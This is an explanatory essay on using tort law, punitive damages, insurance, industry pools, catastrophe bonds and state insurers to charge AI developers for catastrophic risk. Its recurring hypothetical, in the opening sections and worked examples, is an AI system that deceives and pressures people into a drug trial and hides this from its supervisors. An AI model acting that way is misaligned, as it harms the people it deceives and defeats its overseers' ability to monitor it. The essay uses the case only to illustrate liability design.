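A compulsory policy gives a developer and its insurer a reason to prevent losses up to the policy limit. For larger losses, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts charge the developer before the disaster happens. They would do this through punitive damages, which American juries can award on top of a victim's compensation. If an AI system injured a few people in a way that suggested it could have caused a catastrophe, those people would collect compensation for their injuries plus a share of the catastrophe's expected cost.

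Compensation alone cannot address risks too large to insure, because victims could collect little or nothing. Weil made this argument in *Your AI Breaks It?* against Anthropic, which had told California lawmakers that companies should be liable for the catastrophes they actually cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lawsuits that can be filed only after a catastrophe can do nothing about that risk.

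Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. Some participants fall ill and sue. The people who released the system presumably thought it would act properly, and they were lucky that its faults came to light in something as limited as one drug trial. Weil calls such an event a warning shot. The break-in at Hugging Face has some of the same features.

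### How the formula divides the cost

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The expected harm from the uninsurable tail when the developer trained or released the system |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages |
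| CT | The total harm of a size that courts can make the developer pay for, as expected from the same conduct |
| EP | How strongly precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable tail |
| EA | The average of that figure over all the injuries that courts can compensate |

The last two factors are elasticities, which compare one percentage change with another. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the tail risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the tail risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. A plaintiff therefore receives more when preventing their injury would also have made a catastrophe much less likely.

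N depends heavily on the probability of the catastrophe. At $10m a life, roughly the value US regulators use, a million deaths cost $10 trillion. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, N is $10m. If the chance is one in a thousand, N is $10bn.

Now suppose that the system harmed 400 people, as its developer should have expected, and that each lost $100,000. It deceived 100 of them into joining a drug trial and gave the other 300 the wrong dose through ordinary mistakes. Precautions against the deception have an elasticity of 1 and precautions against the dosing mistakes have an elasticity of 0.2, so the average weighted by harm is 0.4. Each victim suffered 1/400 of the total harm, and that share is then scaled by the elasticity for their kind of harm relative to the average.

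| Victims | EP ÷ EA | Punitive damages each if N is $10m | Punitive damages each if N is $10bn | Group total if N is $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people deceived into the trial | 2.5 | $62,500 | $62.5m | $6.25bn |
| 300 people given the wrong dose | 0.5 | $12,500 | $12.5m | $3.75bn |

The awards add up to N in both cases. If the developer had prevented half of the dosing mistakes without making a catastrophe less likely, it would have paid less compensation, but the remaining victims would have shared the same N. If it had made the catastrophe less likely, it would have paid less even with 400 people injured. But a developer that prevented every accident small enough to bring to court would owe no punitive damages, however dangerous its system was.

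American courts do not value deaths at $10m each. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Weil explained that relatives can sue for their own losses, such as income or care, but that in almost every state nobody can recover the value of the dead person's life to that person. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

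### When the warning shot might not come

Weil gives a similar example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). A drug trial injures 100 people, each of whom loses $100,000, and the court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2bn, so each injured person collects $20m in punitive damages.

This makes the developer pay the full $2bn, but only if the trial goes wrong and somebody finds out. If there was only an even chance of that, the developer would expect to pay $1bn for a risk that costs society $2bn, so the court would have to double the award. The formula does this if CT is the harm that the developer should have expected in advance. For example, an even chance of $10m in injuries makes CT $5m, which doubles each plaintiff's share. But Weil's post presenting the formula also treats CT as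 largely a matter of adding up the harm that the system has already done, and a court that calculated CT that way would not double the award.

Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, had recommended the same kind of correction for injurers who often escape suit because nobody catches them. If an injurer pays in only one case out of four, they argued, damages should be four times the harm. Weil extends the idea to developers who would escape paying because the harm would be too large to pay for.

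Each award has to be larger when warning shots are rarer. If a system is 1,000 times as likely to produce a warning shot as a catastrophe, each award has to equal a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. Weil therefore says that at this ratio punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10bn. At that limit, a ratio of 1,000 would be enough to cover the million deaths in the example, while a ratio of ten would cover a catastrophe of only $100bn. Eight billion deaths at $10m each would come to $80 quadrillion, so covering human extinction would take a ratio of eight million.

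So the scheme could charge a developer in full for a large pandemic only if warning shots were common, and for extinction only if they were extremely common. A partial charge would still deter more than none. Weil also argues that few developers would have to lose such a case, because expecting to lose is enough to make them careful. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method fails for catastrophes that come without warning shots. If those turn out to be the main danger, he would consider requiring government approval before models are released, as with drugs.

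### Why the awards lead back to insurance

Large punitive awards, like large accidents, can make a developer judgment-proof. In the worked example, if the tail cost $10bn, a developer with $10bn could pay the punitive damages but would have nothing left. If the injuries had had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the correct award would be $100bn, and the developer could pay only a tenth of it.

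Weil would therefore combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance and require more coverage as a system's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. On the AXRP podcast, he suggested that a licensing agency could estimate the worst harm a system might do and set the coverage at that amount. He would also let a developer insure itself if its investors put up enough capital.

Like Trout, Weil expects insurers to be more cautious than developers, which matters most when a developer does not believe in the danger. His example was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was sceptical of claims that AI could destroy humanity and so would have expected few punitive awards. An insurer would charge for the risk from the day of release, before any lawsuit.

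In the earlier example, the developer with a $2bn policy pays a premium that reflects only about $2m of the $100m a year in expected harm from a possible $100bn accident. If the developer also has a warning shot once every ten years on average, and each one leads to punitive damages of just under $1bn, the policy could pay the awards, and the insurer would have to collect about $98m a year more to cover them. Eliminating the danger would then save the developer about $100m a year. If warning shots came only once in 200 years, each award would have to be nearly $20bn to average the same $98m a year. The policy would pay at most $2bn of each award, which would add only about $10m a year to the premium.

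Punitive damages can make premiums reflect uninsurable risks only if the policy pays those damages, and many states do not allow that. Courts in California and New York, for example, hold that a wrongdoer should bear the punishment itself, not pass it on to an insurer. Delaware allows the coverage, and some of the states that forbid it make an exception for an employer that is liable for an employee's misconduct. Large companies sometimes buy separate policies in Bermuda to get around the prohibition. A frontier developer in a state that forbids the coverage would have to pay punitive damages from its own assets, and its premium would barely change with the risk of disasters too large to insure.

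The usual reason for prohibiting insurance against punitive damages is that the defendant did something so bad that it ought to suffer for it. That reason is weaker under Weil's scheme, because even a careful developer would owe punitive damages as a charge for risk. An insurer that sets its premium by the risk also passes the charge back to the developer. A legislature that created such damages could make them insurable, or require the compulsory policy to cover them. If it did neither, the insurance requirement would secure payment only of compensatory damages.

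The law would also have to define where the uninsurable tail begins. Weil's paper put the line at $1 trillion, which he told AXRP was much higher than existing policies reach. He proposed starting with a low threshold and letting developers prove that they could insure more. If a developer bought a $100bn policy, compensatory damages would cover harms up to $100bn, and only larger harms would count towards N. In 2024, Weil rejected a liability ceiling like the one in nuclear law because he thought it makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims and not to prevent catastrophes.

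### Malice, ratios and people outside the lawsuit

Victims have to establish liability before they can win punitive damages. Weil would make that easier by having courts treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability. He thinks training frontier models is clearly not a common activity, because so few companies can afford the computing power. That would leave courts to decide whether it remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, which he expects lawyers to dispute.

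American courts generally award punitive damages only against a defendant that acted with malice or recklessness, which Weil explained to AXRP as behaviour that even a normal unreasonable person would avoid. A developer that ran the usual tests and misjudged the results would rarely qualify. Weil argues that this requirement serves no purpose if punitive damages exist to correct for harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, because careful injurers can cause such harm too. State courts could drop the requirement but have not, although economists have argued for this for decades. One likely reason is that many judges and lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, which makes it seem wrong to punish a company that did nothing blameworthy.

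Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, says that courts cannot drop the requirement for AI alone, so the change would affect every kind of injury case. A legislature could limit the change to AI. He also says that no court has calculated punitive damages from harm that did not happen.

The nearest precedent is probably *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil company tried to take another firm's drilling revenues with a baseless claim, which cost the other firm $19,000 in legal fees. The jury awarded $10m in punitive damages, 526 times as much, and the US Supreme Court let the award stand. The lead opinion compared the $10m with the millions the victim would have lost if the scheme had worked. It also quoted a hypothetical case in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, yet a jury can reasonably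 award thousands of dollars to teach him a lesson. Weil's warning shots closely resemble that hypothetical, except that the gunman was reckless.

The Court later became stricter. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it overturned $145m in punitive damages against an insurance company that owed $1m in compensation. It said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, though it left room for higher ratios when an outrageous act does little economic damage. In the worked example, the deceived patients would receive less in punitive damages than in compensation if N was $10m. If N was $10bn, they would receive 625 times their compensation in punitive damages, so the formula would exceed the Court's usual limit for the risks that matter most.

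*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle. A smoker's widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5m in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm courts weigh, as in *TXO*, is potential harm to the plaintiff. A jury may still consider the danger to others when it decides how blameworthy the conduct was. Almost all of N is the danger to others. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, each patient in the drug trial would be at most one of them, and under the formula the jury would charge the developer for the rest.

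Weil thinks a statute would help by giving developers fair warning of the penalty, which the Court's due process rulings are partly about. But the Court in *Philip Morris* was also concerned that a defendant cannot contest the claims of people who are not in court. Under Weil's scheme, a developer could call experts to dispute N, which would let it answer the charge as a whole but not any one person's claim. It's hard to predict whether the Court would find that sufficient.

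Legislatures have more freedom than juries to set large sums. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Court upheld an Arkansas law under which a railway had to pay $75 to each passenger it had overcharged by 66 cents, more than a hundred times the loss. That law fixed the penalty within a narrow range in advance, whereas Weil's formula leaves its largest number to a jury. Weil also suggested that legislatures could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This would reduce the windfall for plaintiffs, but it could also make the damages subject to the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The Court has held that the ban does not apply to private lawsuits in which the government neither sues nor takes a share of the damages.

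### What a jury would have to estimate

Juries already put numbers on things that nobody can measure well, such as pain. To estimate N, Weil would have them rely on experts who have tested the model. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, the experts would estimate the probability that it was capable of this and the probability that it would do it if it could. If the system had a 10% chance of being able to cause the disaster that kills a million people, and a 1% chance of doing it if able, the overall chance would be one in a thousand and N would be $10bn. Weil treats the total for all the disasters the experts examine as a minimum, because they will not have thought of everything.

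The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the system. The accident can help experts decide which dangers to examine, but it should not change their estimate of how probable those dangers were, since nobody knew then that it would happen. Jurors who have just heard from the injured patients may find it hard to ignore the accident. Weil says that the way a system failed can show what its developer should have known, so lawyers could argue at length about how much the jury may infer from the accident.

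Weil accepts that juries will get the amount wrong, but argues that this does little harm as long as their errors are not mainly in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. However, if some awards exceed a developer's wealth, its average payment will be lower than the average award. Suppose a developer with $10bn ought to pay $10bn, and juries award $2bn half the time and $18bn the other half. The average award is correct, but the developer expects to pay only $6bn because it can never pay more than $10bn. Even unbiased juries would therefore undercharge developers near the limit of what they can pay, unless insurance covered the rest.

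The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Damages would rise steeply with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways an AI could kill everyone. Weil told AXRP that the formula looks arbitrary, gives every item the same weight, and still leaves plenty of discretion, because it is often debatable whether a system matches an item. He would welcome a statute with a simple formula if someone found a good one, but he did not think the technical knowledge for it existed.

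In 2024 Trout objected to punitive damages for uninsurable risks and preferred the government fee he had proposed. He argued that such damages would be unprecedented, might violate due process and would require a change throughout tort law. He also expected that small accidents linked to catastrophic risks would be hard to identify, and that courts' estimates would be improvised, vary widely and ignore much of the available information. He thought developers would then get a weak and confusing signal about what to fix, and some might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety work.

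Weil answered part of this soon afterwards in an article on tort law as the centerpiece of AI governance, though the article does not mention Trout. Weil says that anyone who regulates or subsidises AI safety has to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, to know which precautions are worth their cost. A jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it knows more than a regulator did beforehand.

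This is a fair reply to the complaint about improvised estimates, but a weaker one to the complaint about a confusing signal, because developers have to decide how much to spend on safety before any jury sets an amount. An insurer could give them a figure earlier by quoting a premium, and Trout himself argues that insurance turns uncertain future costs into certain present ones. But an insurer that covered punitive damages would have to predict both warning shots and jury awards, and it would charge extra for its uncertainty about each.

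### Courts or legislatures

Weil expects courts to act on strict liability first and thinks they will probably leave punitive damages as they are. He prefers legislation in any case, because courts can only decide the cases brought to them. A legislature can set out what developers will owe before the first accident, and only a legislature can require insurance. If AI advanced very quickly, lawsuits would take too long to influence anyone's decisions.

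Weil told AXRP, however, that statutes reforming injury law almost always make it harder to sue, and that many of the state legislators he was talking to were afraid of opposing the technology companies. He hopes public alarm will eventually make bans or moratoria a serious possibility, so that a duty to pay for the harm you risk would look moderate. He wants the proposal to be ready by then.

Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February at which he would again argue for strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. In June, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had argued with two co-authors in 2024 that liability should play a supporting role until proper regulation arrives. He now calls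 liability inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects perverse, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate developers before anything goes wrong.

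## The case for industry pools, catastrophe bonds or a state insurer above the private limit

Juries can award punitive damages for the risk of losses too large to insure only after a smaller accident has reached court. Other proposals would have rival developers, investors or the government help pay for very large losses, and most would charge developers for this cover. The longest-running model is the American system for nuclear power.

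### How American reactor operators share a loss

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers had declined to cover commercial reactors on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a reactor's owner must assume all liability for radioactive harm to the public and, after a severe release, waive most of its legal defences. Compensation for victims comes from layers of funding.

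| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happens | First $500m |
| Retrospective premiums | All 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158.0m each | Next $15.0bn |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to 5% more each | About $0.8bn |
| Above the cap of about $16.3bn | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | The rest |

Operators owe a retrospective premium only if an accident happens. The law limits it to $24.7m a year for each reactor so that one accident does not ruin the whole industry. At that rate the full $158.0m would take more than six years to collect, and victims might have to wait for it.

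Insurers sell the private layer of nuclear liability cover through a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.1m a year for a site with one reactor. That is 0.2% of the $500m limit, whereas insurers told Trout they might charge an AI developer 6% to 10% of the limit.

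The private insurers rate each plant for safety, but nobody estimates risk for the second layer. Operators owe the same share for every reactor, up to $158.0m, so they cannot lower it by being careful. They have a reason to care about safety at other plants, because they owe this share wherever the accident happens. But if one operator pays to make another plant safer, the benefit is spread over all 95 reactors, so each operator would rather leave the expense to someone else. Every pool has this free-rider problem.

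No accident has yet reached the second layer. Three Mile Island produced the most claims, and insurers paid about $71m of the $140m then available in the first layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90bn of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8bn, and Congress would decide whether to pay more. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters say the scheme secures compensation that victims might get later, or not at all, from an ordinary lawsuit.

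*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that Congress prepare a similar system for AI. It takes its figures from a July 2026 report whose 37 co-authors include staff of insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. In that sketch, private cover would pay roughly the first $500m and an industry pool would add low tens of billions. The government would cover losses beyond both, so that developers and insurers keep a stake in preventing them. CSIS recommends preparing the federal layer in stages, because Congress could not judge how large it should be without data on AI losses.

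In the first section's example, a developer with $10bn in assets could cause a $100bn accident, and a precaution costing $300m a year would cut the yearly probability from 2% to 1%. If five developers shared a $20bn pool equally and the law also set a cap like the nuclear one, the developer would owe at most $4bn after its own accident instead of losing everything. The precaution would save it about $45m a year, including $5m on its private premium, and would save the other four $40m each. Their combined gain of about $205m is less than the $300m cost, so they would refuse the precaution even if they cooperated perfectly. Victims would collect $20.5bn, about twice what they could have collected from an uninsured developer, but the pool would deter accidents less than ordinary liability does.

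### Making rivals pay the remainder

The weakness in that example comes from the cap. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which charge solvent insurers to pay the claims of failed ones.

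A court would first decide whether the developer was liable under existing liability law. The developer would pay until it ran out of money, and its rivals would divide the remaining damages in proportion to how risky each was. Friedman would estimate riskiness with a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also uses a formula to set banks' contributions.

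If the accident costs $100bn and the developer has $10bn, four rivals have to find $90bn. The shares below are invented.

| Rival | Share of the remainder | Payment after the accident | Yearly saving if the developer takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $36bn | $360m |
| B | 30% | $27bn | $270m |
| C | 20% | $18bn | $180m |
| D | 10% | $9bn | $90m |

The developer still saves only $100m a year, so it would not spend $300m on the precaution. Rival A would save more than $300m and could profitably pay for it alone. If the precaution cost $700m, no single company would pay for it. A and B together would save only $630m, so C, D or the developer would have to contribute, and each would hope that one of the others did. The five companies would save $1bn between them, but only if they could agree to share the cost.

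Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, describes the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cuts corners because it cannot trust the others not to. Shared liability would give each developer a reason to want the others to be careful. Friedman expects them to cooperate on safety because the liability would be so large. They might share tools for controlling AI systems, or commit to common safety practices and outside audits. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members that take more precautions. He suggests that the statute exempt these agreements from competition law so that developers can make them without fear of being sued.

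An exemption from competition law would not give AI developers any power over a rival that refused to cooperate. A company could offer the rival money or threaten to shut it out of a mutual, but could not inspect its laboratories without permission. Developers guard their methods closely, and a large company might use safety demands to slow down a smaller competitor, which the exemption would make easier.

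The formula also gives developers less incentive to take care than Friedman hopes. He says a safer company would owe less when a rival caused a disaster. But computing power, model size and revenue measure how much a company does, and adopting the precaution would change none of them. The developer's share would stay the same unless the formula also included some measure of care. Shavell found the same difficulty in a tax on activity, except that here the formula sets what a company owes for other companies' accidents.

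Friedman argues that sharing the cost need not make the developer responsible for the harm more careless. If it has to spend everything it owns before anyone else pays, it has as much to lose as it would without the scheme. He considers loosening that condition, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a discovery that would make AI safer, or might lose its staff and technology to a less scrupulous owner. Regulators could set a fixed sum above which rivals pay, and treat the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay. This would weaken the developer's incentive to take care. In the example, a developer that kept half its assets would have only $5bn at stake, so the precaution would be worth $50m to it instead of $100m. Friedman replies that rivals who expected a company to become reckless would watch it more closely.

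An industry pool also depends on rival developers being able to pay. A $100bn accident would probably reduce the value of every AI company, and the bills would arrive just when investors were least willing to lend. Price-Anderson avoids this by capping yearly payments, but a similar cap for AI would delay compensation to victims. After a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the whole industry would be unable to pay the damages. Friedman also warns that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

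### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money to cover losses before they happen. Insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose a version for AI in which each developer would sponsor a bond.

Investors would pay for the bond, and a separate legal entity would hold their money in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly coupon, which serves as the insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the losses. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended. Because the entity would already hold the money, the cover would pay out even if the developer had gone bankrupt, whereas rivals under Friedman's scheme would have to find the money after the accident.

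The contract has to say exactly what counts as a catastrophe. Reti and Weil compare several possible triggers:

- **A court judgment** would be accurate, but the case could take years while victims went unpaid and investors did not know whether they had lost their money.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount, would allow fast payment. Someone would have to choose measurements that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
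- **Total AI losses across the industry** would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but a careless developer would then share the cost of its failures with the others.

The essay suggests combining these, for example by moving the money into escrow when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability. Readers who commented found this part underdeveloped. One asked whether an AI system would control money held in the name of a person who was following its instructions. Another pointed out that the worst catastrophes might leave no courts to issue a judgment.

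To estimate the cost, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year, or an average of $2 for every $100 investors put in. Investors want much more than that for a poorly understood risk, so Reti and Weil assume the developer also pays them 4 to 6 times the expected loss. This multiple has been roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds, and higher for new or poorly modelled risks within that range. The coupon is therefore between 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%.

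They then suppose that five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) each pay about $10m a year. The $50m total would support $500m of cover at a 10% coupon, or about $357m at 14%. Expected payouts would be only $7m to $10m a year, and the remaining $40m or more would be loading.

This cover costs more than the 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned to Trout, and he expects the ordinary market to run out at about $500m. Bonds of that size would add to private insurance without covering much larger losses. Reti and Weil treat $500m as a starting point and think that legal requirements and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3bn and $5bn within years. Regulators could require developers to sponsor a minimum amount of bonds as a condition of a licence.

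The heavy loading would give developers an unusually strong incentive for each dollar of cover. If a developer halved the bond's expected loss from 2% to 1%, the coupon would fall from 10% to 5%. On a $500m bond, the developer would save $25m a year, while investors' expected loss would fall by only $5m. That saving still would not pay for the $300m precaution in the example. A $5bn bond would save $250m, which would be enough when added to the $100m the developer saves on its own assets.

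A developer gets these savings only if somebody notices that it has become safer. Reti and Weil would add to the coupon a surcharge that moves with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. An industry consortium or standards body could build the index from the work of testing organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to disclose information about their risks and accept outside audits, so that investors could judge the price themselves.

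Weil's later objection to licensed auditors also applies to the index, because whoever compiled it would have no money in the bond, and the developers might pay them. Investors would have money at stake and could ignore a score they did not trust, but few of them could judge a frontier model without one. Daniel Reti also has a financial interest in such a market, because he runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk and would be well placed to sell its services there.

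Investors may also want more than the usual multiple. They like hurricane bonds partly because storms have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe large enough to trigger a bond would probably also bring down the shares of AI companies, so an investor who owned both would lose on both. Reti and Weil suggest that hedge funds could collect the coupon while betting against technology shares. The bet would protect a fund in a catastrophe but lose money whenever those shares rose, and the fund would expect the coupon to cover those losses.

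They also say that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest AI was more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might just as well have stayed away because they disliked the trigger or already owned too many technology shares.

### A state insurer that charges for risk

Governments already insure the largest disasters in a sense, because they cannot credibly refuse to help the victims. Trout argued in 2024 that the state should therefore charge AI developers for this cover in advance. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would be compulsory for any developer that trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power, with a fee for each training run.

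The government would put a dollar figure on the harm from each kind of disaster, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate its probability. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the experts thought a training run had a 0.2% chance of causing it, the fee would include $2bn for that disaster. The agency running the programme would not have to inspect the developers itself, which Trout thinks would be costly and would still leave officials knowing less than the companies do.

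The survey would include the developers, who know most about their own systems and have the most to gain from lying about them. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

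Suppose 100 experts say whether a model of a certain size has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a given disaster. In the invented results below, the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share.

| Answer | Average predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 40% | +0.69 |
| No | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen a model do something alarming will suspect that other experts have seen similar things. She expects "yes" to be more common than the average person predicts, and so expects to score best by saying "yes". An expert who has tested models and found nothing worrying expects the same of "no". The full method also rewards accurate predictions of others' answers, so nobody gains by guessing carelessly. Honesty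 is each person's best strategy if nothing else rewards them for lying and they believe enough of the others are honest.

Developers do gain from a lower estimate, because it lowers their fee. If the fee were based on the plain average of 100 estimates, a developer that answered 0% instead of 0.2% would cut a $2bn fee by $20m. The reward for honesty would have to be larger than that, which would make the survey expensive. Trout instead proposes that the agency leave out a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee. The developer could then lower its fee only by persuading its competitors to lie for it, and each competitor could raise its rivals' fees by refusing.

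That would discourage developers from jointly understating the danger, but it could encourage them to exaggerate the danger their competitors pose. Trout would require independent experts to make up the vast majority of those polled. He would also fine anyone who colluded, reward whistleblowers, and bar developers from running their own expert polls just before the official one, because the method fails if people can copy their predictions from a recent survey.

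Even honest experts can share the same wrong view. The method rewards experts for surprisingly popular answers, and nobody checks those answers against events, since the disasters may never happen. Unlike an insurer, an expert who underestimated a risk would lose nothing if the others had made the same mistake. Trout says that the few experiments on the method agree with the theory but that it needs more testing.

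The wording of the survey questions would determine how closely the fee followed a developer's conduct. Trout criticises the fees that reactor operators used to pay for government cover, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output. An operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant. He recommends that the AI fee depend on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's methods, and his sample question is only about the size of a model. A developer that took the $300m precaution would then pay the same fee as one that did not. But he also mentions individual fees. If the experts assessed each company separately and knew about the precaution, the developer's yearly fee in the example would fall from $2bn to $1bn. It would then take the precaution, and also one that cost $700m.

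This scheme gives a developer more reason to be careful than any other above the private limit, because the fee reflects all of the expected harm and not only the part somebody could pay. But the state could not pay for human extinction either. Trout accepts this and says his scheme can also be seen as a corrective tax. It would then have the same difficulty with enormous losses as any such tax. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event. At $10m a life, the fee would be $4 trillion per training run even if that 5% were spread over a thousand runs. Charging it would amount to a ban on training. The agency could choose a lower figure, but officials would then be deciding how much risk to allow, which the scheme's survey was supposed to prevent.

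Trout would spend the fees on programmes in the public interest, including research that developers need to lower their risk. Each developer would choose which projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions by a formula called quadratic financing. The total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4m, the project gets $4m and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1m each, it gets $16m, of which the government pays $12m.

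The formula favours research that many developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave to the others. But it is easy to abuse. A developer that divided its $4m among four companies it secretly controlled would collect the same $12m, and a few developers could promise to support each other's pet projects. Trout accepts that the government would need defences against both. Frontier developers are so few that they could easily arrange such deals, though the government could perhaps easily notice them.

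### A public backstop without a risk-based price

The government can also cover the largest losses without charging risk-based premiums. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial property policies, and construction projects stopped because lenders required that cover. Congress responded in late 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (Insurance Journal, *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee*, 2026).

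America's Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the Treasury shares the cost of large attacks. Under the terms renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The Treasury then pays 80% of the insurer's further losses and the insurer pays the rest. The Treasury contributes only if the industry's total losses exceed $200m, and stops contributing when they reach $100bn in a year. It charges no premium in advance, so it doesn't have to estimate the risk. It can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, which policyholders pay regardless of how careful they are.

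According to CSIS, the July 2026 report treats this design as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has produced moral hazard. The danger would be greater for AI, because a frontier developer controls much of the risk it would be insuring. The owner of an office tower can do little to stop a terrorist, so cheap cover does not make an attack much more likely.

Suppose the developer in the example must buy $40bn of cover, as in the first section, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above $5bn without charging for it. After the $100bn accident, the insurer would pay the first $5bn and a fifth of the next $35bn, or $12bn in all. The precaution would then lower the premium by $120m a year instead of $400m. The developer would also save $100m on its own assets, but the total saving of $220m is less than the $300m the precaution costs, so it would not take the precaution. Without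 the free government cover, it would save $500m and take it.

The backstop looks better if no insurer would sell $40bn of cover without it. The precaution saved the developer only $120m under the $2bn policy in the earlier example. Whether public money strengthens or weakens precautions depends on how much more risk it leads insurers to take on. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good.

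A public reinsurer could charge for its cover. Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026) propose a federal reinsurer for property and put risk pricing first in its design. For frontier AI, the government would need someone to estimate the risk, so it would again have to ask experts or rely on private insurers' prices.

The law would also have to define which events count. Under the terrorism act, the government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies that an attack was terrorism. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann (2026) asks whether a programme designed for physical attacks could cope with a catastrophic cyberattack. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, has proposed a federal reinsurer for cyber losses. FDD (2025) argues that recovering the money afterwards could keep the cost to taxpayers close to zero. FDD (2026) says that a cyber programme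 would need a different structure from the one for terrorism.

AI would be harder still, because the same software might serve thousands of policyholders and fail for all of them at once. CSIS recommends deciding in advance what kind of failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It points to the drug company Merck, whose insurers refused to pay about $1.4bn for damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because they considered the attack an act of war. The case did not settle until January 2024.

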